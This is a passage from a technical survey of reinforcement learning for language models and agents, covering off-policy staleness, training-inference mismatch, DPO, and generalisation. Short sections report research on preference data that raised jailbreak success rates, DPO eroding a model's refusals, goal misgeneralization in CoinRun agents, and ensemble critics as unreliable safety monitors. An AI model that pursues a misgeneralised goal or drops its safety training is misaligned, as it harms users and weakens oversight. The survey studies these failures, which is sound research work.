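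If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. The group average replaces a critic, but it is crude because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

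### Two ways to go off-policy

Some answers take much longer to write than others. If the learner waits for the slowest one, most of the hardware sits idle. Many developers therefore use *asynchronous* training, in which some machines write answers while others update the model. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the average time per PPO training step from 411 seconds to 237 in maths tests.

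The training data is stale because the machines that generate it use an older copy of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits in a queue. Suppose version 100 of the model writes the first half of an answer and version 102 writes the second half. The learner has reached version 104 when the answer is finished and version 110 when it uses the answer. The average token is then 3 updates old when the answer is finished and 9 updates old when the learner uses it.

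The software creates a second mismatch even when there is no lag. Developers usually generate answers with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding after each step means the order can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

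The effect is usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the two programs, running the same 8-billion-parameter model, produce different most likely next tokens. After "The problem states", one gives the highest probability to "that" and the other to a colon and a new line. In typical training batches, the two programs' probabilities for the same token differed by a factor of up to about 2.7.

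The mismatch between training and inference is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, so every later layer receives different inputs. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these routing disagreements greatly increase the number of extreme differences.

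### When asynchronous training collapses

How far the model moves away from its old copy depends on both the number of updates and their size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the two together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, using plain GRPO with no correction for staleness. The generating machines received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. A run counted as collapsed if its average training reward suddenly dropped by a large amount. Both models gave the same results:

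| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse at 32 updates | Collapse at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends roughly on the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. Every run stayed stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the interval, although the grid is too coarse to establish the exact relationship.

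The timing of an unstable run's collapse depends only on the learning rate. In every Llama run that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tested at an interval of 16, this product was twice as large.

Song and colleagues explain this with a model of how the parameters drift. The optimiser rescales the gradients, so each update moves the parameters by a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If stale data keeps pushing the parameters in the same direction, the total distance depends on the sum of the learning rates over those updates. The run collapses when the parameters leave the region where old answers are still useful for guiding updates. The refresh interval affects whether the push can sustain itself. This explanation depends on assumptions about real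 training runs that the paper argues for but doesn't prove.

The collapse times are also approximate because the researchers could detect a collapse only at a refresh. With an interval of 32, the earliest time they could record was 32. They ran most settings only once, but three runs of the 3B model at that interval gave the same collapse times.

The unstable runs could improve at first on both training and test problems, so a rising reward does not prove that a run is stable. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the collapse came at update 320, and an engineer who stopped after 300 updates would have missed it. The similarity between successive gradients, a common warning sign, first fell to the level of a stable run and rose only shortly before the collapse.

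Lowering the learning rate can remove the instability or only delay collapse, and the only way to tell is to train past the training budget. Song and colleagues did this for the 3B model at an interval of 32. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the run was still stable after about 1,400 updates, compared with a budget of 400.

### Numerical precision or optimisation?

In 2025, several research groups linked collapses to the software mismatch. As a simple fix, Qi and colleagues proposed switching from the usual BF16 number format to FP16, which rounds about eight times more finely.

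*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect of the mismatch by removing it completely. Its generating program, VeXact, reproduces the training program's probabilities bit for bit. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained on-policy with REINFORCE, once using vLLM to generate text and once using VeXact. Accuracy on a held-out maths competition fell from 29% to 7% after step 280 with vLLM, but kept improving with VeXact and reached 53%. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so it can cause a collapse by itself.

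GRPO also requires choosing which program supplies the old probability in its ratio. The training program can recompute it, but then the denominator isn't the probability with which the model actually chose the token. Using the generating program's number makes the denominator correct, but each update still improves the model as the training program computes it. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantages, compared with none under VeXact. On a smaller model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact but fell to about 0.4 with the other two approaches, and later to almost zero with the recomputed probability.

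The mismatch between the training and generating programs also matters after training, because users get the generating program's version of the model. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) load each updated model into the generating program before accepting it. They undo the update if that program gives good answers too little probability, or bad answers too much, compared with the training program. In tests with 8-bit generation, which makes the mismatch larger, this method gave the best average results on two Qwen3 models.

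Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that numerical precision alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300, even with a finer number format. Most of the importance weights they tried only delayed the collapse. But cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, which wouldn't happen if it were just random rounding noise. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the model into regions where small numerical differences have large effects.

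Their remedy is to lower the learning rate as training nears instability. Early in training, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They multiply the step number at which this happens by about 1.8, then halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

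These results are compatible. VeXact removed the mismatch without changing the learning rate, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate without changing the software, and both prevented a collapse. Collapse seems to require both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. However, the lower learning rate might only have delayed the collapse. If a budget like the one in the asynchronous runs applied here, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would move the collapse from step 300 to about step 3,000.

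### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Identical arithmetic in both programs | Software mismatch | Staleness, and generation is slower |
| Capped or masked token weights | The probability of each token, given the text before it | The probability of reaching that text |
| Weights for whole answers | The probability of the complete answer | High variance, or bias from capping |
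| Limits on lag | The age of the data | Software mismatch, plus idle time or discarded answers |
| Corrected advantages | Outcomes that depended on how the old model continued | Errors in the critic, and bias from clipping |
| Lower learning rate | How far the model moves while the data ages | The source of the mismatch, and learning is slower |

**Token weights.** The full importance weight of a token combines both problems. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, write it as

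$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where μ is the model in the generating program and π is the model in the training program. The first factor measures the software mismatch and the second measures staleness. If a learner clips only the product, the two can hide each other. A software factor of 0.7 and a staleness factor of 1.5 give 1.05, which looks harmless.

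Separating them requires π_old, the training program's probability under the old weights. By the time an answer arrives, the system may have overwritten those weights. Engineers can store old versions, run a second model to compute the missing probabilities, or pause generation before each update. Each option takes extra memory or time. Guan and colleagues show that a common shortcut, blending the old and new probabilities, only shifts the clipping limits.

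Even with the right numbers, exact weights are too erratic. On a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated a bound on the error of exact weighting that was more than twenty times the corresponding figure without any correction. A fixed cap on the weights helps, but it mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about. If p is the training program's probability and ε is the difference between the programs in log-odds, the weight is

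$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 1, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.02 and a token with p = 0.1 gets 2.55, although the programs disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), which is lower for tokens with higher p. Of the corrections they compared, this one had the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models.

A weight for the whole answer also accounts for how likely the current model is to reach each token, but it multiplies thousands of ratios and can become very large. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off in capping these weights. The cap keeps updates from becoming too large, but it adds more bias as the data gets older, because more weights exceed it.

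The method from He and colleagues caps the average weight of a group of answers instead of each answer's weight. Suppose four answers have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 4, and the cap is 1.2. A method that discards every answer above the cap would lose the fourth. The group average is 1.3, so their method multiplies all four weights by 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92, which preserves the direction of the update. In their experiments, this worked best among the stable methods when delays were long.

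Token weights and whole-answer checks can also complement each other. In the VeXact tests, capping token weights and rejecting answers with a large total software mismatch gave the results closest to those of the run without mismatch.

When Li and colleagues allowed older answers into training, early learning slowed, most clearly when answers could be up to eight updates old. But a strict limit leaves machines idle, and discarding the oldest answers tends to remove long answers to hard problems. Their method discards answers only when the queue gets too long. When measuring lag, it counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to lag from generation if the updated model still assigns the text about the same probability. In the same training time, average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training, and the method matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU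 time.

**Advantages.** Suppose an answer starts with a good plan that the old model usually botched but the current model would carry out well. Token weights correct for how often each model chooses the plan. The recorded outcome is still a failure, though, so the update makes the plan less likely. Hu and colleagues call this *advantage staleness*. COPC, their method, trains a critic and weights each later temporal-difference error δ by a clipped ratio ρ̄:

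$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

Clipping makes the critic evaluate a policy between the old one and the new one, as in V-trace. COPC also excludes tokens whose own ratios are too far from 1.

| Average accuracy (%) | Maths with tools | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| Best other asynchronous method | 48.3 | 41.8 |
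| COPC without corrected advantages | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

On the search task, most of the other methods collapsed late in training, and COPC without its corrected advantages also got sharply worse, but full COPC stayed stable. On maths, its final accuracy was similar at every level of staleness from 8 to 64 steps. COPC added about 1% to the time per step. These results come from one small model per task.

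The two corrections also interact, so engineers have to tune them together. Looser clipping of the advantages improved accuracy when token masking was strict but reduced it when masking was loose.

### Learning well from old answers

Some methods use far older data. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) had the model generate the answers for 1,024 updates in one round. A run of 4,096 updates then needed only four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 in a standard setup.

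With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and learning levelled off. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first but later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to the text in bad answers that follows a token the model has become very unlikely to produce. If training has made an early token 10,000 times less likely than before, the current model would almost never reach the text after it. But the later tokens still have ordinary ratios of their own, so GRPO keeps pushing their probabilities down.

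Ignoring the text after the unlikely words prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the words themselves did not. The final method drops a whole bad answer if it contains an unlikely word. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and made training about 1.5 times as fast on average.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace the GRPO objective altogether. Their method, OAPL, maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model μ that wrote the answers. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy π* for this objective satisfies

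$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

for every answer y to a prompt x. OAPL estimates V* from a group of answers and trains the model to make the two sides of the first equation equal, by least squares.

Suppose the old model gets half its answers right and β is 1. Then V* is ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.62, so the target is 0.38 for a correct answer and −0.62 for a wrong one. Correct answers should become 1.46 times as likely and wrong ones 0.54 times as likely, which raises the success rate from 50% to 73%. The target stays fixed until the old model is refreshed, so repeated updates on the same answers don't keep pushing the model beyond that point.

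On three maths competitions, OAPL beat GRPO with importance weights, although OAPL refreshed its old copy of the model only every 50 updates and GRPO's data was at most one update old. OAPL also learned stably with an interval of 100 updates. At its learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an interval of 50, the product of learning rate and interval was about 16 times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. This suggests that the limit comes from plain GRPO rather than from old data itself, although the comparison isn't controlled because the models and settings differed.

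In a programming test, Ritter and colleagues trained a model with OAPL and allowed a lag of about 400 updates. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, after learning from about 200,000 answers instead of 650,000. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL because they reported the best of four saved versions of their model, and they couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

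### Why Q-learning is rare here

Ritter and colleagues describe OAPL as a form of value learning because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio to estimate an advantage. Ordinary Q-learning is rarely used to train language models. Yang and colleagues list value-based methods, off-policy actor-critic training and bootstrapping among the least explored options.

Several features of text make Q-learning unattractive. The large number of actions makes overestimation worse. The highest of DQN's ten noisy estimates was 1.54 too high on average. With the same noise and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the highest estimate would be about 4.4 too high. The reward also comes at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and one-step updates pass it back one token at a time. A pretrained model supplies probabilities, not values, so a Q-learner has to learn the values from scratch.

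A Monte Carlo estimate is a simple alternative that needs no critic. Because the environment only appends tokens, a developer can return to any point in an answer, let the model finish it several times and average the rewards.

Attempts to use Q-functions in language model training have so far tended to avoid generating text from a token-level Q-function alone. In 2022, Snell and colleagues adapted implicit Q-learning to fixed sets of dialogues and used the learned values to adjust the token probabilities of an ordinary language model. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced ArCHer, which trains an off-policy critic on whole messages instead of tokens and uses a policy-gradient method to train the model to write each message. They reported about 100 times the sample efficiency of existing methods on tasks with many turns. This suggests that off-policy critics may be most useful for agents,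 whose interactions are slow and can't always be restarted from the middle.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference training can work without generating any new answers. Each example in the dataset is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on these pairs without a separate reward model.

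It starts from the same kind of objective as OAPL, but the penalty is for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Z(x) cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss that depends only on the two answers:

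$$L = -\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

The derivation requires coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The data contains only pairs in which people preferred A to B. Consider two trained models:

| | A | B | C |
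|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Second model | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Both models make answer A four times as likely as answer B, so they have the same loss. If answer C is harmful, the second model is very dangerous, but the loss does not reflect this. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was supposed to prevent this, but DPO applies it only through the recorded answers.

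Online training with the same penalty would sample answers from the second model, find C nine times out of ten and measure how far the model had moved. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need data that covers everything the model could come to write, while online methods need coverage only of policies close to the reference model. Online training can still fail, because a learned reward model may also be wrong about C.

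Experiments mostly favour online training. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training at equal distances from the reference model and found that online training did better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap by itself. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing good ones. Similarly, the passive Atari agents could predict returns on the recorded data but still played badly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming tasks, and that DPO could favour answers outside its data.

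### Whose answers make a model safe?

Developers often take the preferred answers from a stronger model to improve the data, but this can backfire in safety training. In *More is Less* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with DPO on pairs from different sources, then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts designed to get around safety training that produced a harmful answer.

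Models trained only on their own answers, both preferred and rejected, were the safest. The attack success rate was much higher when GPT-4o or a larger model from the same family wrote the preferred answers and the trained model wrote the rejected ones. Data from several models improved scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have chosen the less safe option.

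The likely reason is that a simple classifier could easily distinguish the two kinds of answers. A model can then reduce the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer harmful.

Training a model on its own answers can also fail. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many pairs, both answers were refusals, and lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowered that of the preferred one because the model represented them similarly. The lost probability went to answers that weren't in the data, including harmful ones. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations reduced the problem.

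## Behaviour outside the training data

A trained policy eventually encounters situations that its data didn't contain, either because the data has gaps or because the environment has changed since training. Harmful answers that appear in no preference pair are one example. On-policy training helps with gaps but much less with changes in the environment.

### Gaps and changes

Suppose a delivery robot learns by copying a driver who always keeps to the middle of a corridor. If the robot drifts towards the wall, the environment is unchanged, but the data has a gap because it contains no examples of steering back. If someone moves the wall, the environment has changed, and even complete records of the old corridor can mislead the robot.

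Levine and colleagues explain why gaps in the training data do more harm in long tasks. Suppose the copied policy makes a mistake with probability ε in familiar states, and one mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes until the task ends. Over H steps, the expected number of mistakes then grows with εH². With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, it is about 5. If the training data covers the states that the policy itself reaches, the number grows only with εH, which is 0.1 here.

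An on-policy agent automatically collects data on its current behaviour. If it drifts towards a wall, its next batch includes the drift and the rewards that followed. However, its data can't cover changes to the environment that haven't happened yet, such as someone moving the wall.

Some new tasks fall between the two cases. *Explore-Go* and a related paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), distinguish states that an agent could have reached during training from states that it couldn't. A robot that starts its rounds in an unusual corner faces a new task, but it could have visited that corner during training, so better exploration would have prepared it.

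### A bridge one cell away

Leike and colleagues tested how agents handle a changed environment, using the same set of gridworlds as the off-switch and whisky tests. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. It trains on one map and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

On the test maps, off-policy Rainbow averaged −72.5 and on-policy A2C averaged −78.5, while a safe crossing would score well above zero. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

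The agents could see the whole grid, including the lava. But the lava never moved during training, so a policy that memorised the route earned as much reward as one that responded to the lava's position. Both algorithms had this problem, and the six-point gap between them is weak evidence about off-policy learning.

Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training map, because the test map would have been familiar to an agent trained on many variants. They suggest that an agent trained on one map could still cope if it watched for lava as it moved, or if it chose the route furthest from the lava in case the map was slightly wrong.

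### Training on many levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels at random. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels, for 200 million steps each. With small sets, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. PPO collected fresh data from its own policy throughout training, so on-policy training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a new level.

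In another experiment, the agents played a fixed sequence of levels and advanced only when they completed one. They learned to get through the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general. Atari agents train in a similar way, on nearly identical situations each time, so a high Atari score can't show whether an agent has learned a general skill or only how to get through those particular situations.

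Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow and found that PPO performed more consistently, though Rainbow was significantly better in several games. Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings and improved only after the researchers averaged its gradients over eight parallel workers. Both agents trained and tested on the full range of levels, so this comparison measures how well they learn from varied data, not how well they transfer from a few levels to others.

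Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues found that some popular improvements to DQN raise Atari scores but don't help on Procgen (*A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*). They concluded that part of the research on DQN had overfitted to tasks with too little variety.

### Why value-based agents did worse

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) traces much of the difference to exploration. Its first experiment uses a grid of 25 squares and a table of values, which rules out neural networks as the cause. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and the goal is in another. In the test, the agent starts in a third corner of the same grid.

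One Q-learning agent explored with random moves. Another used an exploration bonus for actions it had rarely tried, choosing the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far and N(s,a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s. At the best setting, c = 45, an action tried 100 times in 10,000 steps still gets a bonus of about 14, while reaching the goal is worth only 2. This agent therefore keeps visiting squares that have nothing to do with its training route.

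Both agents quickly found the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route, while the one with random moves did much worse, even at its best setting of 90% random moves. The random-move agent's table was correct along the routes that agent used and poor elsewhere. Results were similar in a second experiment, in which wind sometimes blew the agent off course during the test.

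Two on-policy methods with equally simple exploration, a policy gradient and a version of Sarsa with multi-step returns, also beat Q-learning with random moves. Jiang and colleagues think the longer returns helped, because these update even rarely visited states after a single good episode. The advantage may therefore come from the length of the returns rather than from on-policy data.

They then built a value-based agent for Procgen called EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). Its network has several output heads, and each head i predicts a range of possible returns θ, from the worst (j = 1) to the best (j = N). The agent splits its uncertainty into two parts:

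$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2$$

Here M is the number of heads, θ̄_j is the heads' average for outcome j, and Q is the overall average. Suppose there are two heads and two outcomes. If both heads predict a return of 0 for the first outcome and 10 for the second, their predictions match but the return varies by outcome, so σ²_epi is 0 and σ²_ale is 25. If one head predicts 0 for both outcomes and the other predicts 10 for both, σ²_epi is 25 and σ²_ale is 0. More data can reduce only the disagreement between heads, so EDE explores where σ²_epi is high.

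The distinction matters in Procgen because the same screen can appear in levels with different outcomes, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The agent did significantly worse on the test levels when it explored according to its total uncertainty instead.

EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based method. It also beat PPO and matched or exceeded IDAAC, the strongest PPO-based method in the comparison, depending on how scores were averaged across games. So an agent that learns from a replay buffer can still do well on new levels. Part of EDE's improvement came from running several copies of the agent with different amounts of exploration, which collects more varied data. EDE is also about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

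Better exploration can change what a policy learns even when its training score stays the same. In one Procgen game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. If swimming up always works in training, the rules "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" produce the same behaviour. An agent that has met the big fish from every direction has data that distinguishes the two rules.

Exploration during training cannot always reach the situations an agent is tested on. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats all of Procgen's test levels as unreachable from the training levels, because the range of possible levels is so large. Visiting more of the training levels can then only make the network more likely to learn something that carries over to the test levels.

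### Offline agents on new levels

An offline agent can't explore. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded a million steps per game from trained PPO agents on 200 Procgen levels. They trained offline methods, including BCQ, CQL and IQL, on these records and tested them on 100 new levels.

Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the records, beat all the other offline methods on both old and new levels. It still did worse than PPO. (PPO had learned from 25 million steps of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being on-policy.)

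Cloning also beat the offline methods when half the data came from a PPO agent with only half the expert's score. This is surprising, because learning values should help most when the data is mixed. When the researchers trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the offline methods matched or beat cloning on most games. The difficulty seems to be learning from many levels at once. With mixed data, all the methods' scores fell by about the same amount from the training levels to new ones, but IQL, for instance, already did badly on the training levels. A small drop on new levels is therefore not a good sign by itself, since, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a random policy has no drop at all.

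The researchers also varied the data:

| Change to the data | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|
| From 200 levels to as many as 100,000, with a million steps in total | Large improvement |
| From one million steps to ten million, all from 200 levels | Slight improvement |

A million steps spread over 200 levels gives about 5,000 steps per level. More data from those levels fills gaps in the agent's knowledge of them but teaches it little about other levels.

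Human demonstrations on WebShop, a simulated shopping website, gave a similar result. Cloning scored higher than BCQ and CQL on new shopping requests. With longer training, all three improved on the old requests and got worse on new ones.

Imitation can also perform worse outside its training data. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compared cloning with PPO on navigation tasks. On combinations of start and goal seen in training, cloning succeeded about 96% of the time and took more direct routes than PPO. On new combinations, cloning's performance fell, while PPO reached the goal 96.75% of the time. PPO was better at reaching the goal than at finding the shortest route, as one would expect from an agent that had practised recovering from its own detours.

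Another option is to practise in a learned simulator, or *world model*. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains such a model on recorded data and selects the most informative imagined situations for practice. On new levels of seven Procgen games, it beat the offline methods it was compared with. *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) instead modifies the offline methods and proves that, under its assumptions, the resulting policies are close to the best possible in new environments.

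### When pessimism carries over badly

Pessimism protects an offline agent from actions that its data lacks. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the pattern of this pessimism matters more than the amount in new environments, although one might expect too much of it to make the agent overly cautious.

Their experiment uses a two-jointed arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart. In testing, it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole setup doesn't change which movement is best, so a good policy should ignore the angle.

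If pessimism lowers every action value by 100 at all four training points, the best action stays the best and the angle still makes no difference. Now suppose the data covers one action well at the top of the circle but badly at the bottom, so its penalty differs between the two. The best action may still have the highest value at all four points, but the network has learned that the angle matters, and it can apply this false pattern to the points in between.

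Weltevrede and colleagues proved, for extremely wide networks and tasks with this kind of symmetry, that a uniform penalty of any size can leave the policy optimal in new environments, as long as the best action's value stays far enough above the others. A much smaller but uneven penalty can make the policy fail. With ordinary networks, test results stayed close to optimal under a uniform penalty about ten times the largest possible return, but got worse as an uneven penalty grew.

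The data determines where the penalties apply, and few datasets cover every situation equally. The remedy that worked best with IQL and CQL was to train the policy to choose the same movement in rotated copies of a state. To use this method, an engineer must know which differences the agent should ignore.

### Good values, bad policy

An offline agent can also fail in the environment that produced its data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether such failures come from the value estimates, the step that turns them into a policy, or the policy's behaviour in states missing from the data.

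They trained different policies from the same value estimates, in more than 15,000 runs on eight kinds of task. Following the critic's slope while staying near the data, as TD3+BC does, was at least as good as weighted imitation, IQL's usual method, in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with varied, low-quality data, the first method scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99. An engineer who saw only the lower score might have blamed the critic, even though both methods used the same value estimates.

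Park and colleagues took policies trained offline with IQL and trained them further online. They measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's, both in recorded states and in the states the policy reached. In many of the six tasks, online training reduced the error in the states the policy reached but left it unchanged in recorded states. In these tasks, the offline policy had already learned about as much as it could in the recorded states, and it performed badly because its actions led it to states the data didn't cover.

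More varied data helped here too. Data from experts with random noise added to their actions generally produced better policies than clean expert data, even though the recorded actions were worse. The noise takes the expert into awkward states, so the data includes examples of recovering from them.

For cases where nobody can collect new data, Park and colleagues propose adjusting each action while the agent is running:

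$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

A related method keeps training the policy on the states it visits. Both methods improved results on many tasks while leaving the critic frozen. Suppose the critic's estimate is −(a − 1)², the policy proposes a = 0.5 and β is 0.1. The slope is 1, so the action moves to 0.6, closer to the critic's best action of 1. If the floor has become slippery and the best action is now 0, the same adjustment moves the action further from the best one, and the frozen critic is not updated to correct the error. These methods help when the critic generalises better than the policy, which is plausible for gaps in the data but much less certain after the environment changes.

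### Can a critic give a warning?

A critic outputs a value estimate for any input, including inputs unlike its training data, so a high estimate doesn't mean that the training data covered similar situations. Disagreement between several critics is a more promising way to detect unfamiliar situations. An engineer could program a robot to stop and call for help whenever the variance of the critics' estimates passes some threshold.

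EDE's results show that disagreement contains useful information about what an agent has yet to learn. But Jiang and colleagues used it to choose where to explore, not to detect danger after training. They note that such estimates generally contain errors, and that even biased ones are useful for exploration. Errors are more serious in a safety monitor, which can fail to warn of an accident if it misjudges a state, than in exploration, where the same mistake wastes a few steps.

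The quality of the signal also depends on how uncertainty is estimated, since another method did much worse than EDE with the same number of ensemble members. EDE's heads share most of one network. If the shared part processes a shifted bridge as though it were the old one, all the heads receive familiar features and can agree on the wrong answer. Separate critics trained on the same data can also share mistakes, as the experiments with offline agents and cost critics showed.

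The critic does not always value what the actor pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents typically ran past it to the end. They had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. On-policy training hadn't prevented this because reaching the end and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward.

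The critic had learned something different again, giving the highest values to states in which the agent was touching a wall and hadn't yet passed it. The actor ran past the wall whenever it could, but if it had followed the critic, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. An alarm based on falling values would therefore go off because the agent had passed the wall, not because it had missed the coin.

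More varied training fixed this particular mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. But the engineers had to know to vary the coin's position.

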